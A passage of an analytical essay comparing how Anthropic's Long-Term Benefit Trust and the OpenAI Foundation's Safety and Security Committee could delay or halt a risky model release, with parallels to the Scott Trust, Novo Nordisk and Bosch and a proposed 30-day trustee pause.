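Sharma suggests that a company's finance chief should calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Mowshowitz's figures give a rough estimate for Anthropic. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $5.2 billion (45%) more than in the previous quarter. If a delay wiped out that much growth for one quarter, the company could easily bear the loss, because it had $131 billion on hand. But it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, which it can pay for only if it keeps growing, so it might not be able to afford several delays. Employees with shares would bear some of the cost, and they might also be voting on the designated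 director.

Anthropic's trust also faces rivals with votes of their own, whereas no shareholder can outvote the Scott Trust or the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Anthropic's founders can fill three board seats and need only one more vote. Bosch is the closest parallel, since employees and unions fill half of its supervisory board, but there the controlling body's side has the tie-breaking vote. At Anthropic, the chief executive had the tie-breaking vote before the flotation.

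It is also harder to show that Anthropic has betrayed its purpose. Anyone can see whether the Guardian has a new owner or Bosch is still independent, but two careful directors could read the same test results and disagree about whether releasing a model serves humanity in the long run, especially since they also have to consider shareholders. Some of the evidence would be too sensitive to publish, because it might describe how to use the model in a cyberattack. Trustees who wanted support from employees or the public might be unable to explain their concerns.

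The last difference is how reversible the harm is. The Scott Trust can't stop a reckless article either, and can only dismiss the editor afterwards. That is usually enough, because the paper can print a correction and pay damages. For decisions that are hard to undo, such as a sale of the company, the founders of older trusts often added a veto. Novo Nordisk's foundation has no special power to stop a dangerous drug, but drug regulators do. An AI company in the United States generally doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model.

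Anthropic can partly reverse a release, because it provides Claude over the internet and can withdraw a model. But withdrawing the model would not undo a cyberattack already carried out with its help, or recover a stolen copy. A new board that votes a few weeks after the release would be too late to prevent that sort of harm.

### The case for appointment alone

Defenders of the trust can reply that the example starts too late, because the power to appoint directors has most of its effect before anyone proposes a release. If the trustees choose directors who take safety seriously, executives will expect hard questions and will test a model for longer before bringing it to the board. Nothing in the public record would show this, because the dangerous proposal would never reach a vote.

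Limiting the trustees to appointing directors also keeps them out of management. If they could halt any release, they would have to study every one, which would require staff and technical advice. They would probably also start discussing plans with executives long before a launch. They could then end up managing the company, as the chair of Novo Nordisk's foundation did, and would find it harder to judge a release they had helped to plan.

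Expertise is another reason to leave the decision with directors. None of the four trustees serving in October 2026 had a background in AI safety research. It would also be a serious matter if three part-time trustees, a majority of the four, could stop the main product of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

The directors the trust has chosen are not AI safety specialists either, which weakens the argument about expertise. The trustees' influence over executives also depends on a threat that is hard to carry out quickly. That threat might work well against a chief executive who neglects safety for years, but it is much weaker against one who wants to release a model this month.

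The worry that trustees would become managers is more persuasive. A power to halt releases would need limits, and whoever held it would need good information without helping to run the company. OpenAI's arrangement is an attempt to meet these conditions.

### The OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object, on terms set out in the office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

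OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all meetings of its board and board committees. He receives the information directors regularly get and anything else they are given about safety. He can therefore follow a release from the start without voting on the company's business plans.

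If OpenAI's management proposed the release in the example, the committee could halt it on day 7, assuming three days to study the evidence and four to discuss it, as in the quick estimate for Anthropic. The committee would not have to persuade or replace any of the company's directors, so a split on the company's board would not matter.

The two companies' directors must also weigh safety differently. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the restructuring, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions that officials in California and Delaware won from OpenAI. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit, so a director can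 lawfully argue that a delay would cost shareholders too much.

OpenAI would also find it hard to weaken the committee quietly. The foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a charter change that would remove its sole right to appoint directors. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. The Anthropic trust's veto over some Risk Reports has no comparable protection.

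### Would the committee use its power?

The main objection to OpenAI's arrangement is that the people overseeing the company are too close to it, since many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that in this position it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly giving out grants.

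The agreement does little to separate the two boards. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, were not on the company's board. The committee's other members may sit on the company's board, so people who helped approve a product plan could later vote on whether to halt it. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, as a director. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can bring technical knowledge and some independence from the company.

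The foundation also has money at stake. According to LAist, it received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. If halting a release reduced the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trustees do not have this conflict. The rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission should help, but it is hard to prove that money influenced a committee member's judgement.

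Outsiders also have little way of knowing how the committee works. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and its leaders must meet the attorney general's office regularly, but Aprill points out that such companies don't have to make much public. Normally, Altman or somebody he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee must be willing to overrule a chief executive who has already survived one attempt to remove him. An independent review found that the board had dismissed him over a breakdown in trust and not over AI safety, so that attempt doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to a safety halt.

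Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. This also seems a fair judgement of the power to halt releases, which removes the delays and vote counting that would hold up Anthropic's trustees but does not ensure that committee members will be independent or brave.

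A temporary version might suit Anthropic better. The trustees could have the right to postpone a release once, for up to 30 days, if they gave the board written reasons. The directors would still make the final decision, so the trustees would not be managing the company. Thirty days would cover the quick estimate of 14 days and leave time for a week-long employee vote. Sharma recommends that companies settle in advance who can order a pause, what evidence would justify it and what must change before work restarts. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release.

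Even a 30-day pause could hurt the company if competitors released their own models in the meantime. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to improve its AI. The trustees would therefore need to save the power for serious cases. They would also need a candidate for director ready, because 30 days would be far too short if they took as long to find one as they did after Kreps resigned.
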